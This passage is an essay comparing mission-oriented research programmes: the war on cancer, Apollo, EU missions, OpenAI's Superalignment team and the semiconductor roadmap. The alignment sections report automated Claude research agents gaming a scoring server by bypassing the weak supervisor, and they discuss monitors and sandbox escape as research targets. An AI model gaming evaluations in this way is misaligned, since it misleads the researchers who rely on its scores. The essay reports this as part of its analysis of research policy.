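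The idea was reasonable, since Peyton Rous had shown in 1911 that a virus could cause tumours in chickens, and researchers had since found viruses that caused leukaemia in mice and cats. But viruses turned out to cause only around a tenth of human cancers worldwide, and the programme concentrated on a different type of virus from the ones that cause most of those. In 1974 an outside committee led by the geneticist Norton Zinder criticised the programme for starting a targeted effort without enough basic knowledge, and for giving too many contracts to a small circle of researchers.

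The programme's most important legacy came from testing a theory that was half right. In 1969 two NCI scientists, Robert Huebner and George Todaro, proposed that all animals inherit cancer-causing genes from ancient viral infections, and that these genes stay silent until something activates them. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, at the University of California, San Francisco, wanted to know where such genes came from, and the virus programme partly funded their work.

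Rous's chicken virus was ideal for this because it has only four genes, and only one of them, *src*, makes cells cancerous. Bishop, Varmus and their colleagues compared the virus with a mutant that had lost this gene. They made a radioactive piece of DNA that matched only the missing part, then looked for the same sequence in the DNA of healthy birds. They found it in chickens, and in slightly different forms in quails, turkeys, ducks and emus. The differences were larger in birds less closely related to chickens. This pattern fits an ordinary gene that evolved along with the birds, not a recent infection.

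So the virus had picked up *src* from a chicken, not the other way round. The team published this result in 1976, and it suggested that cancer could begin when something damaged a cell's own genes, with no virus involved. By 1982 researchers had found a human bladder tumour in which a single changed letter of DNA had turned a normal gene into a cancer gene. Bishop and Varmus won a Nobel Prize in 1989, and drugs that target the products of such genes reached patients about a decade later.

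A mistaken premise led to this discovery because the viruses were useful to study even if they did not cause most human cancers. They carried a single cancer gene and were small enough to take apart. The programme's managers could not have planned for that, but they funded people who were free to ask a different question. Mistaken premises can still do harm, though. Many of the programme's other contracts led nowhere, and ordinary grants might have paid for the same discovery.

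### What American wartime research left behind

Unplanned benefits are easier to measure when a mission was large and ended long ago. During the Second World War, Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) spent roughly half a billion dollars on more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities. Its work included radar, explosives and the mass production of penicillin.

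Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on all the inventions OSRD funded to study the later effects of its contracts. The contracts helped create clusters of high-technology industry around the country, with more new companies and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, about 25 years after OSRD closed. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the technologies OSRD had supported.

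This is much better evidence than a list of famous inventions, because it covers the whole programme. But it mostly shows the effect of heavy spending on applied research in particular places, and doesn't isolate the effect of having a mission. OSRD's goal was to win the war, and the armed forces were ready to use whatever it produced. Gross and Sampat note in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to repeat the wartime effort often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, instead of OSRD's much wider range of work.

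### Why Apollo is a poor model for social problems

In *Public R&D and social challenges* (2012), Foray, Mowery and Nelson argue that the Manhattan Project and Apollo are the wrong models for problems such as climate change and disease. Nelson, the economist who reconstructed the history of the transistor, had long asked why a country that could reach the Moon could not fix its slums.

Their argument rests on four differences. Each of the two projects aimed at one technological capability and ended when it achieved that, whereas work on climate or health has to continue for decades. The agency that paid for the technology also used it, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to adopt it. The technology did not have to compete with established products whose makers had political influence. And the federal government provided all the money, while a new energy system needs a lot of private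 investment.

A government can pay for a better electric heat pump and still fail to get it widely used if builders don't know how to install it, gas companies lobby against it and households prefer the boiler they have. The Moon landing didn't depend on consumer choice in this way, since NASA's astronauts used the lander the agency gave them.

Foray and his colleagues still see a place for missions, but think long-running public programmes in defence, farming and health offer better lessons. They recommend stable funding, several competing approaches, wide access to results and demonstrations in real use. They also want managers to know what users need without letting users control the research. Established companies tend to favour small improvements to what they already sell, as happened when powerful farming groups gained influence over American agricultural research.

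### The European Union's missions

Mazzucato's report helped shape the five missions that the European Union launched in September 2021. Research Professional News' *Missions to be judged on ‘clear research and innovation content’* lists their subjects as healthy waters, adaptation to climate change, cancer, climate-neutral cities and soil health. The cities mission aims for 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030, which auditors could test once they agreed how to count emissions. The cancer mission's target, to improve the lives of more than three million people by 2030, is much harder to check because almost any improvement could count.

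The European Commission reviewed the missions after two years. UKRO's *Results of the First Review of EU Missions Published* reports that the Commission examined their selection, governance, budgets and progress, and concluded that they had potential. Joanneum Research's *Q&A Horizon Europe* reports that the Commission found the early results "encouraging". These judgements are weak evidence of whether the missions will reach their goals, because the Commission was reviewing its own policy and every deadline was years away.

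The Commission also recommended a sixth mission, to make neighbourhoods "beautiful, sustainable and inclusive" by 2035. It has a deadline, but people could disagree about whether a neighbourhood is beautiful.

Evaluators also have trouble separating the missions' effects from those of other programmes and events. Technopolis Group's *Critical optimism* describes an assessment, over 4,000 pages long, of the EU's research on the green transition. Besides the relevant missions, it covered about 1,000 other projects and 21 partnerships. If a city cuts its emissions, the cause could be a mission, one of those projects or partnerships, national policy or the price of gas.

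### The argument over the "mission economy"

The most sustained criticism of Mazzucato's ideas comes from a group of mostly Swedish economists. In *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy*, Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2023) argue that progress depends on many people trying things, with markets weeding out the failures. They say governments lack the knowledge to choose missions well and rarely lose their own money when they are wrong, while companies learn to compete for their favour. One of their cases is a Brazilian programme to revive shipbuilding. Employment in the industry rose from 1,900 in 2000 to 82,500 in 2014, then fell to 46,000 by 2016 after corruption scandals.

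They overstate their case when they quote Foray and his colleagues as saying that mission-oriented policies are not the right models for today's problems. Foray and his colleagues were writing about the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and in the next sentence they say that well-designed missions can be very valuable.

In the same collection, *The State of the Entrepreneurial State* (Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues, 2024) looked for every mission that researchers had described with some kind of data and found 49.

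| Finding | Share of the 49 missions |
|---|---|
| Still running | 59% |
| Described as successful | 33% |
| Described as failed | 8% |
| Had a deadline | About half |
| Had a cost-benefit analysis | None |

About 80% of the finished missions were counted as successes, but that figure may be too high. The classification relied on how the original studies described each mission, very few of the missions had a formal evaluation, and researchers may be more likely to write about missions that went well. Missions in technology and farming succeeded more often than those with social or environmental aims, which fits the argument of Foray and his colleagues.

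The review is also hard to use as evidence against Mazzucato, because most of the 49 missions would not meet her criteria. One mission's goal was simply to "Establish a vital and innovative biotechnology landscape". A better test is the US campaign to end homelessness, which set separate five-year and ten-year targets and involved many organisations. Henrekson and colleagues report that federal spending doubled between 2010 and 2022 while the number of homeless people hardly changed. The campaign certainly failed by its own targets. Yet homelessness among veterans, which had its own target and a dedicated government department, fell by more than half over the same period. The total number of homeless people might also have risen without the extra money, since rents went up sharply.

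In 2022 Mazzucato dismissed the group's previous book as an attack on a "strawman" and promised a longer reply, which Henrekson and colleagues say they never received. Her 2018 report had already answered part of their case, saying that social problems are harder than going to the Moon and that governments should choose the problem and leave the solutions to others. In an earlier exchange, Nesta's *Response to Geoff Mulgan's blog on "Public intellectuals"*, she argued that governments create and shape markets as well as correct their failures, so economists need a theory of how governments can do this well. These arguments fairly correct the claim that she wants officials to plan innovation in detail, but they don't address the complaint that almost nobody has measured whether missions are worth their cost.

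### What differed between Apollo and the war on cancer

| | Apollo | War on cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to use the results | NASA | Doctors, patients, drug companies and smokers |
| Basic principles at the start | Well understood | Mostly unknown |
| Finish | Astronauts back on Earth | No agreed point |
| Undirected work | Supplied the route to the Moon | Supplied the cancer genes |

The two missions differed in the first three ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Other cases help a little. In the "green revolution", foundations paid for better varieties of wheat and rice, and millions of separate farmers adopted them, so a mission can succeed with many customers instead of one if they have good reason to want the result. The NCI's attempt to halve the cancer death rate suggests that a visible finish is not enough. Knowledge of the basic principles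 therefore looks the most important of the three, at least for a mission with a short deadline.

Undirected research helped Apollo before the mission began and the war on cancer while it was under way. Apollo's managers could soon commit to one design because researchers had already explored the ideas it used. The war on cancer needed discoveries that nobody had yet made, and it did best where it funded scientists who were free to follow unexpected results.

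Alignment research has plenty of room for undirected work, and a few large AI companies together come fairly close to being a single customer for it. But it has no visible finish, except for narrow goals such as a sandbox that a red team cannot escape, and researchers still don't know the principles that determine what aims a trained network will have. In both these respects it is more like cancer research in 1971 than Apollo in 1961. OpenAI nevertheless gave itself four years to solve the central problem.

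## OpenAI's Superalignment team: a four-year alignment mission

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. OpenAI called such systems superintelligence and thought they could arrive within the decade. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. The team was to solve the core technical problems in four years, using 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by the time of the announcement. Leike called this share of computing power "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

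The announcement had the boldness, deadline and budget that Mazzucato wants in a mission, but no measurable target. In a footnote, OpenAI said that solving the problem would include giving evidence and arguments that convinced machine-learning and safety researchers. Those researchers disagree about what the problem is, so OpenAI could have judged it solved by the deadline even if they did not agree.

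### The plan

Companies trained chatbots largely by having people rate their answers, which stops working once people can't check them. To solve this problem for superintelligence, OpenAI wanted to first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to run the research on a much larger scale.

People would first have to be able to trust this system, so the plan had three steps.

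1. Train it on tasks that people find hard to judge. Other AI systems would help people evaluate its work, and the team would study how lessons from tasks people can judge carry over to tasks they can't.
2. Check the trained system by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

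The automated researcher would then help align a somewhat more capable system, which would help align the next.

This is backchaining from a distant problem to a tool that somebody might build soon. The obvious objection is that the plan is circular, since it relies on an AI system to solve alignment before people know how to align AI systems. Leike accepted that nobody knew how to align superintelligence, but argued that people only had to align the next generation of models, which he thought was substantially easier. His answer works if people can still check the first automated researcher's results. If they can't, a subtle or deliberate mistake could pass from each generation to the next.

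### The weak-to-strong experiments

The team's best-known result came five months later. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a supervisor knows less than the system it trains. They couldn't test this with people and superintelligence, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

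They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, making plenty of mistakes. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

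Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 70%, and a copy of the student trained with perfect supervision gets 80%. The student has recovered 10 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the perfectly supervised copy, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers, mistakes included, would score 0.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
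|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about half, with GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close | Training models of intermediate size in turn |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10% | First training the student on the conversations without their ratings |

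The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the reward for confidence raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. But no method worked on every task, and the worst results came on the task closest to how companies align chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that rating answers would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

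They also explained why the experiment may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4 had also probably read something like the test questions during training, whereas no text demonstrates superhuman knowledge. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), a later study of image recognition, found that the PGR fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened. On OpenAI's language questions, the PGR had risen with the size of the student, so nobody can simply extend either trend to superintelligence.

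Even so, this was a good stand-in for the final problem because it had a score, any laboratory could run it on small models, and the team listed the ways it might mislead. Later papers, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), used the same set-up and measure.

To bring in outside researchers, OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants in December 2023 for research on aligning superhuman AI, with support from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a $150,000 fellowship. Applicants did not need experience in alignment.

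### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. The team had lasted a little over ten of its planned 48 months.

Leike gave his reasons for leaving on the social network X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Sutskever made no such complaints when he left.

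That month, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Fortune cited about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team. According to Fortune, OpenAI had also never told the team how it would calculate the share, or whether most of it might come only in the fourth year.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it promises 20% of them, and 500 units two years later, the 20 units it owes are 4% of the new total. Because the 20 units are spread over four years, the share in use at any one time is even smaller.

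For comparison, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety in one week of July 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. Anthropic called this figure conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. It also said that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model. A percentage is therefore a poor measure of a company's safety effort, but a team promised a share of computing power can at least check whether it receives that share.

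### The automated alignment researcher in 2026

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and researchers there have since tried the central idea of his plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Leike co-wrote, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem to work on. Each copy had its own workspace, a vague suggestion about where to start, a forum for sharing results with the others, and a server that returned a PGR for each attempt.

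Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. Most of their methods were simple and intuitive, but a few struck the researchers as alien. In one of these, an agent kept only half of the training examples, favouring those whose labels matched the labels of similar examples in the strong model's internal representation, and recovered 75% of the gap.

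The conditions of the comparison favored the agents, which worked for far more hours, could submit unlimited attempts, and were free to invent methods while the people tuned old ones. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and less well on code (0.47). But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

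The agents also cheated. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one that noticed the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify such entries because they understood the problem well. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

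A second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), went beyond a single score. Claude agents developed training methods against ten problems that public tests already measure, such as deception and flattery. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because a test can determine whether a fix works. They contrast them with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where a person who cannot judge the work could miss an automated researcher's mistakes.

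AI systems now do a lot of ordinary research as well. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how automated each kind was. Claude was therefore rating its own share of the work, and it rated none of the work as fully autonomous.

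Outside evaluators reached a similar conclusion by other means. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with about 80% of the current speed-up tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

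OpenAI has also set new target dates for its research. In October 2025 Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal, with a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

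The second date, for building the automated researcher, is eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline for both building one and using it to solve the problem. In 2023 OpenAI wanted a system to do alignment research, but it now wants one that advances both deep learning and alignment. Such a system could make models more capable faster than it makes them safe.

### What failed

The mission failed most clearly in OpenAI's commitment to it. Leike and Fortune's sources could all have had grievances, but OpenAI broke up the team with more than three years left, which it would hardly have done if the mission were still a priority. Its alignment researchers needed chips that its product teams also wanted, and the same executives decided between them, whereas NASA's engineers did not compete for their budget with colleagues who could earn money from the same rockets. OpenAI's promise also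 had no schedule and no outside body to enforce it.

The team's method, using AI to do alignment research, has held up better than the team did. Within three years of the announcement, AI agents were doing useful alignment research on problems with a measurable score. Much of that ability came from general progress in AI, as ARIA expected it would for proof-writing. This doesn't show that the whole plan would have worked, because people also need to be able to trust the agents' work on problems without a score, and that still depends on alignment researchers.

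The goal is the hardest of the three to judge. In May 2024, nobody could tell whether the team was ahead of schedule, because it had published no milestones between its first experiments and a solution. Burns and colleagues wrote that they did not have a complete answer to what would convince them they had solved the problem.

There is also a good case that four years was too short to test the plan. It relied mainly on automated researchers, which did not exist in 2023, and the models of the time could not have run a research project for days. Agents that could do so on the weak-to-strong problem appeared in April 2026, so the team would have had about 15 months to apply them to everything else. The models were also changing. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 OpenAI's researchers first saw results that convinced them they could scale up models that reason at length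 before answering. The weak-to-strong experiments used an earlier kind of model, so the team would have had to repeat much of its work.

OpenAI chose four years because it thought superintelligence might arrive by 2030 and a later solution would be little use, not because it thought the research would take that long. If the research needs ten years, a longer deadline helps only if companies also delay the systems that make the research necessary.

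### Proposals for a public crash programme

Some people think governments should take on the work instead. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Under his proposal, the US government would bring the leading companies together to share their plans in confidence and work jointly on safety. It would also build highly secure data centres where the companies could train and test dangerous models.

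This would deal with two weaknesses of OpenAI's mission, since no single company could cancel it and researchers would have access to the best models. The strongest objection is that a secret government project with the best researchers and chips could also build superintelligence, and other countries couldn't tell whether it was doing that or safety research. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would respond to a Manhattan Project for advanced AI with threats or sabotage. They were writing about a project to build such systems, but a safety project that looked the same from outside could provoke the same response.

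An international laboratory would be easier for other countries to inspect. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues considered an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would give safety researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. The main difficulty, as they acknowledged, is that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models, and that those companies might refuse to share their models. European governments founded CERN to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone, and they own what they built. Governments could also buy chips together for a safety laboratory, but they would need a law or a contract to get the models.

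In *A+AI*, Byrd (2024) asks the US government to fund a "crash project" on reducing the threats from AI, from disinformation to autonomous weapons. A project that broad has no obvious end point. Narrowing it to alignment would not give it one, because Byrd also writes that nobody can yet define what alignment would mean.

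## The semiconductor roadmap and what an alignment roadmap would need

American chip makers once considered a crash programme too. In 1991 a government advisory committee proposed developing a one-gigabit memory chip by 2000, about a generation ahead of forecasts, and industry leaders called for an "Apollo-like" effort. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017) reports that many companies thought the goal unachievable and too expensive, and that the effort never started. The companies instead wrote a shared technology roadmap, which they and their foreign rivals updated for more than two decades.

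### From SEMATECH to an international roadmap

In the 1980s Japanese companies took over most of the market for memory chips, largely because they manufactured more efficiently and with fewer defects. In 1987, 14 US chip makers and the US government responded by founding SEMATECH, a research consortium to which each side contributed about $100 million a year. The companies were unwilling to share their manufacturing secrets, so SEMATECH instead helped the American firms that made their equipment. By 1991 better equipment had cut Japan's advantage in yield, the share of chips that work, from 50% to 9%. Khan credits SEMATECH with only part of the American recovery, because US companies had also moved into more profitable products and trade policy had changed.

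SEMATECH's planners began by holding workshops on what each part of the manufacturing process would need. The US trade association for chip makers took over this planning in 1992, with Intel co-founder Gordon Moore in charge. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), written by two people who worked on the roadmap, describes a three-day meeting in Texas that November, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government set out what the industry would need over the next 15 years. They split into 11 working groups, each covering an area such as packaging or lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon).

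The association published new editions in 1994 and 1997. Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined, and the first full International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) appeared in 1999. By 2001, 839 volunteer experts were working on it. Just over half worked for chip makers, and most of the others came from suppliers and research organisations.

### How the table worked

The roadmap's organisers started by assuming that Moore's law would continue, and asked what engineers would have to develop to make that possible. Moore had observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was growing exponentially, and the industry came to expect it to double every 18 to 24 months. Many experts challenged the organisers' assumption in 1994, but they couldn't agree on how much slower progress would be, so the organisers kept it.

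If each feature on a chip shrinks to 0.7 times its width and length, its area roughly halves (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and about twice as many features fit in the same space. The 1992 table applied roughly this step every three years, from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.35 in 1995, 0.25 in 1998 and eventually 0.10 in 2007.

The working groups then derived more specific requirements, including costs. In 1992, processing a square centimetre of silicon cost about $4, and the roadmap allotted 35% of that to lithography. A lithography machine maker could therefore see how fine a pattern its customers would need in 1998 and how much they could spend on printing it, about $1.40 per square centimetre. It also needed to know the date, because equipment makers had to finish their tools one to two years before chip production began.

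The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) explains that a central committee set the headline targets partly because the working groups tended to be too cautious about their own areas. The groups coloured each cell of their tables to show how ready the industry was. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew of one they could manufacture. Engineers called the red region the "Red Brick Wall". Red targets were warnings, and the experts expected the industry to reach some of them late and others never.

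The semiconductor roadmap listed possible solutions only as examples, because its organisers didn't want to discourage other ideas. None of its targets were binding, and the organisers warned companies not to use them in legal disputes.

### From Moore's law to a gate insulator

One of the red cells concerned a layer of insulation less than two nanometres (0.002 micrometres) thick. A transistor on a chip is a switch, and the voltage on its gate determines whether current flows through the channel underneath. The insulation stops current from leaking between the gate and the channel.

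1. To stay on Moore's law, engineers had to shrink the transistor. The 2001 table gave a gate length of 65 nanometres for that year and 25 for 2007.
2. A shorter gate has less control over the channel unless the insulation is also thinner.
3. Engineers had already made the usual insulator, silicon dioxide, so thin that electrons could tunnel straight through it. This wastes power even when a device is idle, which is a serious problem for anything that runs on a battery.
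4. They therefore needed a material that could be thicker but still let the gate control the channel.

The relevant property is the dielectric constant, κ. For silicon dioxide it is about 3.9, so a layer of another material has the same electrical effect as a layer of silicon dioxide with

equivalent thickness = actual thickness × 3.9 / κ

If κ is 20, a layer 5 nanometres thick has about the same capacitance as 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, but far fewer electrons get through. The usual silicon gate would have cancelled most of the benefit, so engineers had to replace it with a metal one. By this point, an assumption about the whole industry had become a problem a materials scientist could work on: finding a high-κ insulator that works with a metal gate on a production line.

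*Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) tells the history of this problem. Carver Mead, a Caltech professor, calculated in 1971 that leakage would become serious at a thickness of about 5 nanometres. By 1991 Moore was asking what the industry would do about it, and Gargini writes that nobody would act until the international roadmap brought companies and governments together. When researchers had promising materials, SEMATECH declined to build prototypes and instead paid IMEC, a Belgian research centre, $12 million for three years of this work.

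Gargini helped lead the roadmap and now chairs its successor, so he has reason to give it a lot of credit. Engineers at Intel and elsewhere had started looking for new insulators in the mid-1990s, before the roadmap became international. But the roadmap gave everyone the same estimate of when they would need them. In 2001 it put the date at around 2005, and the first chips with high-κ insulation and metal gates went into production in 2007.

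### How accurate the roadmap was

The industry shrank its chips faster than the first roadmap expected. The 1992 table forecast 100 nanometres for 2007. According to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007), memory makers had reached 90 nanometres by 2004, and the figure for 2007 was 65 nanometres. These figures are half-pitches, meaning half the distance from one wire to the next in the tightest layer. Gates were smaller, at 25 nanometres. The 2001 edition had forecast both 2007 figures exactly.

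Companies later made such comparisons harder by choosing their own definitions of a chip generation, or "node", whose name had originally referred to the half-pitch. The numbers in the names then fell faster than the size of the chips' features, and the roadmap's organisers stopped using the term. Gargini calculates that by the original definition, the most advanced chips of 2023 were at about 12 nanometres, although companies were selling them as 5 or 3.

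Other forecasts were less accurate.

| Requirement | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| High-κ gate insulation | Around 2005 (2001 edition) | Production in 2007 |
| New transistor shapes such as the FinFET | About 2007 (2001 edition) | Production in 2011 |
| Processor speed | 53.2 GHz in 2018 (2003 edition) | Levelled off at about 5–6 GHz |
| κ of the insulation between wires | Below 2 in 2004 (1994 edition) | In 2004 engineers doubted that going below 2.5 was worth the cost |

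The first two forecasts were late but useful. A FinFET has a raised channel with the gate wrapped around it, which gives the gate more control. Strained silicon, which entered production in 2003, is a crystal stretched or squeezed so that it carries current more easily. Strained silicon, high-κ gates and FinFETs kept transistors improving when simply shrinking them no longer worked. Academic researchers had proposed strained silicon and FinFETs long before the industry needed them.

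The forecast of processor speed was much worse. The 2001 edition's targets, reproduced in Kahng (2002), rose from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007. But faster processors produce more heat, and by about 2003 Intel's chips were producing as much as manufacturers could affordably remove. Companies began to put several slower processors on one chip instead. The roadmap's organisers kept the old trend until 2007, when they cut the expected growth from about 17% a year to 8%. Over 15 years, that cut reduces the expected increase in speed from about tenfold to threefold. The new forecast still reached 14.3 GHz in 2022, more than twice what companies achieved.

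The insulation between a chip's wires needs a low dielectric constant (κ), because a high one slows the signals. According to figures from the 1994 roadmap reproduced by the University of Texas at Austin, κ had to fall from 4.0 in 1995 to 2.3 in 2001 and below 2 in 2004. Baklanov, a researcher at IMEC, writes that the same roadmap projected a κ below 1.5 within ten years. A vacuum has a κ of 1, so a solid with a κ below 1.5 has to be mostly empty space, which makes it weak and hard to manufacture.

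Successive editions postponed the target without abandoning it. The 1997 edition projected a κ of about 2.0 in around 2003, but four years later the date had moved to around 2012. ITRS's *Interconnect Summary* (2013) acknowledged that slow progress had been a central issue ten years earlier. *Alternative Strategies May Supplant Low-k Materials Development for Future ICs* (2004) reported that participants at a SEMATECH meeting that year already expected future work to focus more on improving processes and designs than on new materials. In a comment on Semiconductor Digest's summary of the 2013 edition, a reader who had worked on these materials complained that the targets had probably wasted more than a billion dollars. That figure is a guess, but chemists and equipment makers did spend years pursuing targets that nobody met.

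### Whether the roadmap caused progress

Moore's law was 27 years old when the first roadmap appeared, and Khan finds that the early editions mostly extended existing trends. On this evidence, the roadmap could have recorded progress that would have happened anyway.

Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Gordon Moore used Moore's law from the start to drive innovation at his companies, sell their chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep pace with the law only if other firms developed the right materials and equipment in time. Moore and his colleagues therefore promoted it throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps, which determined the direction and pace of everyone's research and strengthened Intel's position.

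Khan reports that many scholars consider Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the roadmap's organisers partly agreed. They thought companies measured themselves against the roadmap and tried to keep up with each other. This could also explain why chips shrank faster than planned, because a company that only met the published date could expect a rival to beat it. But Intel had decided to speed up its product cycle in 1989, before the first roadmap, so competition alone might have had the same effect.

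The roadmap's failures are better evidence of its effect than its successes. Low-κ insulation had a published target, dates, willing suppliers and ample funding, just as gate insulation did. If setting a target had been enough, both would have arrived roughly on time. The roadmap therefore probably helped companies coordinate their work on problems that had solutions, but it couldn't make a solution exist. Nobody can measure how much time it saved, because there was no comparable chip industry without a roadmap.

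### Why it ended

The international roadmap depended on many companies having the same needs. A new factory cost $600–800 million in the 1990s but over $2 billion by the early 2000s, and most companies could no longer afford one. Khan reports that the number of firms with their own leading-edge factories fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 in 2015. The remaining firms could deal directly with their suppliers. In 2012, for example, Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC each bought a stake in ASML, the leading maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

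Customers' needs also diverged. For decades almost everyone had benefited from smaller, faster, cheaper transistors, but companies such as Google and Apple began to design chips for their own purposes, and a single table could no longer describe what the whole industry wanted.

The last edition of the semiconductor roadmap came out in July 2016. HPCwire quotes the US trade association as saying that industry leaders, whose needs were changing, wanted "new ways to advance semiconductor research". The engineering society IEEE sponsors the successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which covers whole computer systems as well as chips. Many of the same experts work on it, but it doesn't set a common pace for the industry the way the old one did.

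### What an alignment roadmap would need

Chip makers had a measure they all understood, a trend they could extrapolate, reasons to share their needs with rivals, and suppliers who had to know the schedule. Alignment research has some of these for a few narrow problems, but none for the field as a whole.

Feature size was a good measure because anyone with a microscope could check it, and because smaller transistors were also cheaper and usually faster. In alignment, by contrast, lowering a lie detector's false-alarm rate doesn't make a sandbox more secure or improve a model's aims. Even feature size stopped being reliable once companies used it in their marketing. An AI company that could choose its own tests would also be tempted to make its results look good, so outsiders would need to run the measurements.

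An alignment roadmap could base its dates on the growth of AI capabilities, which is the clearest trend in AI. Suppose an AI agent works for 8 hours without help and takes 100 actions an hour, and its developer will accept one false alarm per run from the monitor that watches it. The monitor can then raise false alarms on at most 1 in 800 actions. If the length of a run doubles every six months, it will reach 128 hours in two years, and the limit will be 1 in 12,800. The chip makers derived their requirement for gate insulation from a trend in the same way. It would be sensible to tie such requirements to a level of capability as well as a year, because forecasts of AI progress are often wrong.

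Chip companies could not have made the next generation of transistors as planned without a new gate insulator, so they had to find one before they could sell the product. An AI company, however, can train and sell a more capable model even if nobody has built a good enough monitor for it. An alignment roadmap would therefore need a regulator or the companies themselves to stop a release when a requirement for it was still unmet.

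Chip makers could share their needs because they competed on products and manufacturing methods, and none wanted to pay for a new kind of lithography machine alone. AI companies similarly share an interest in preventing a disaster that would bring strict regulation on all of them. But some of their safety results also reveal how their models work or help make models more capable, so the companies could share a list of what they need more easily than the methods they have developed.

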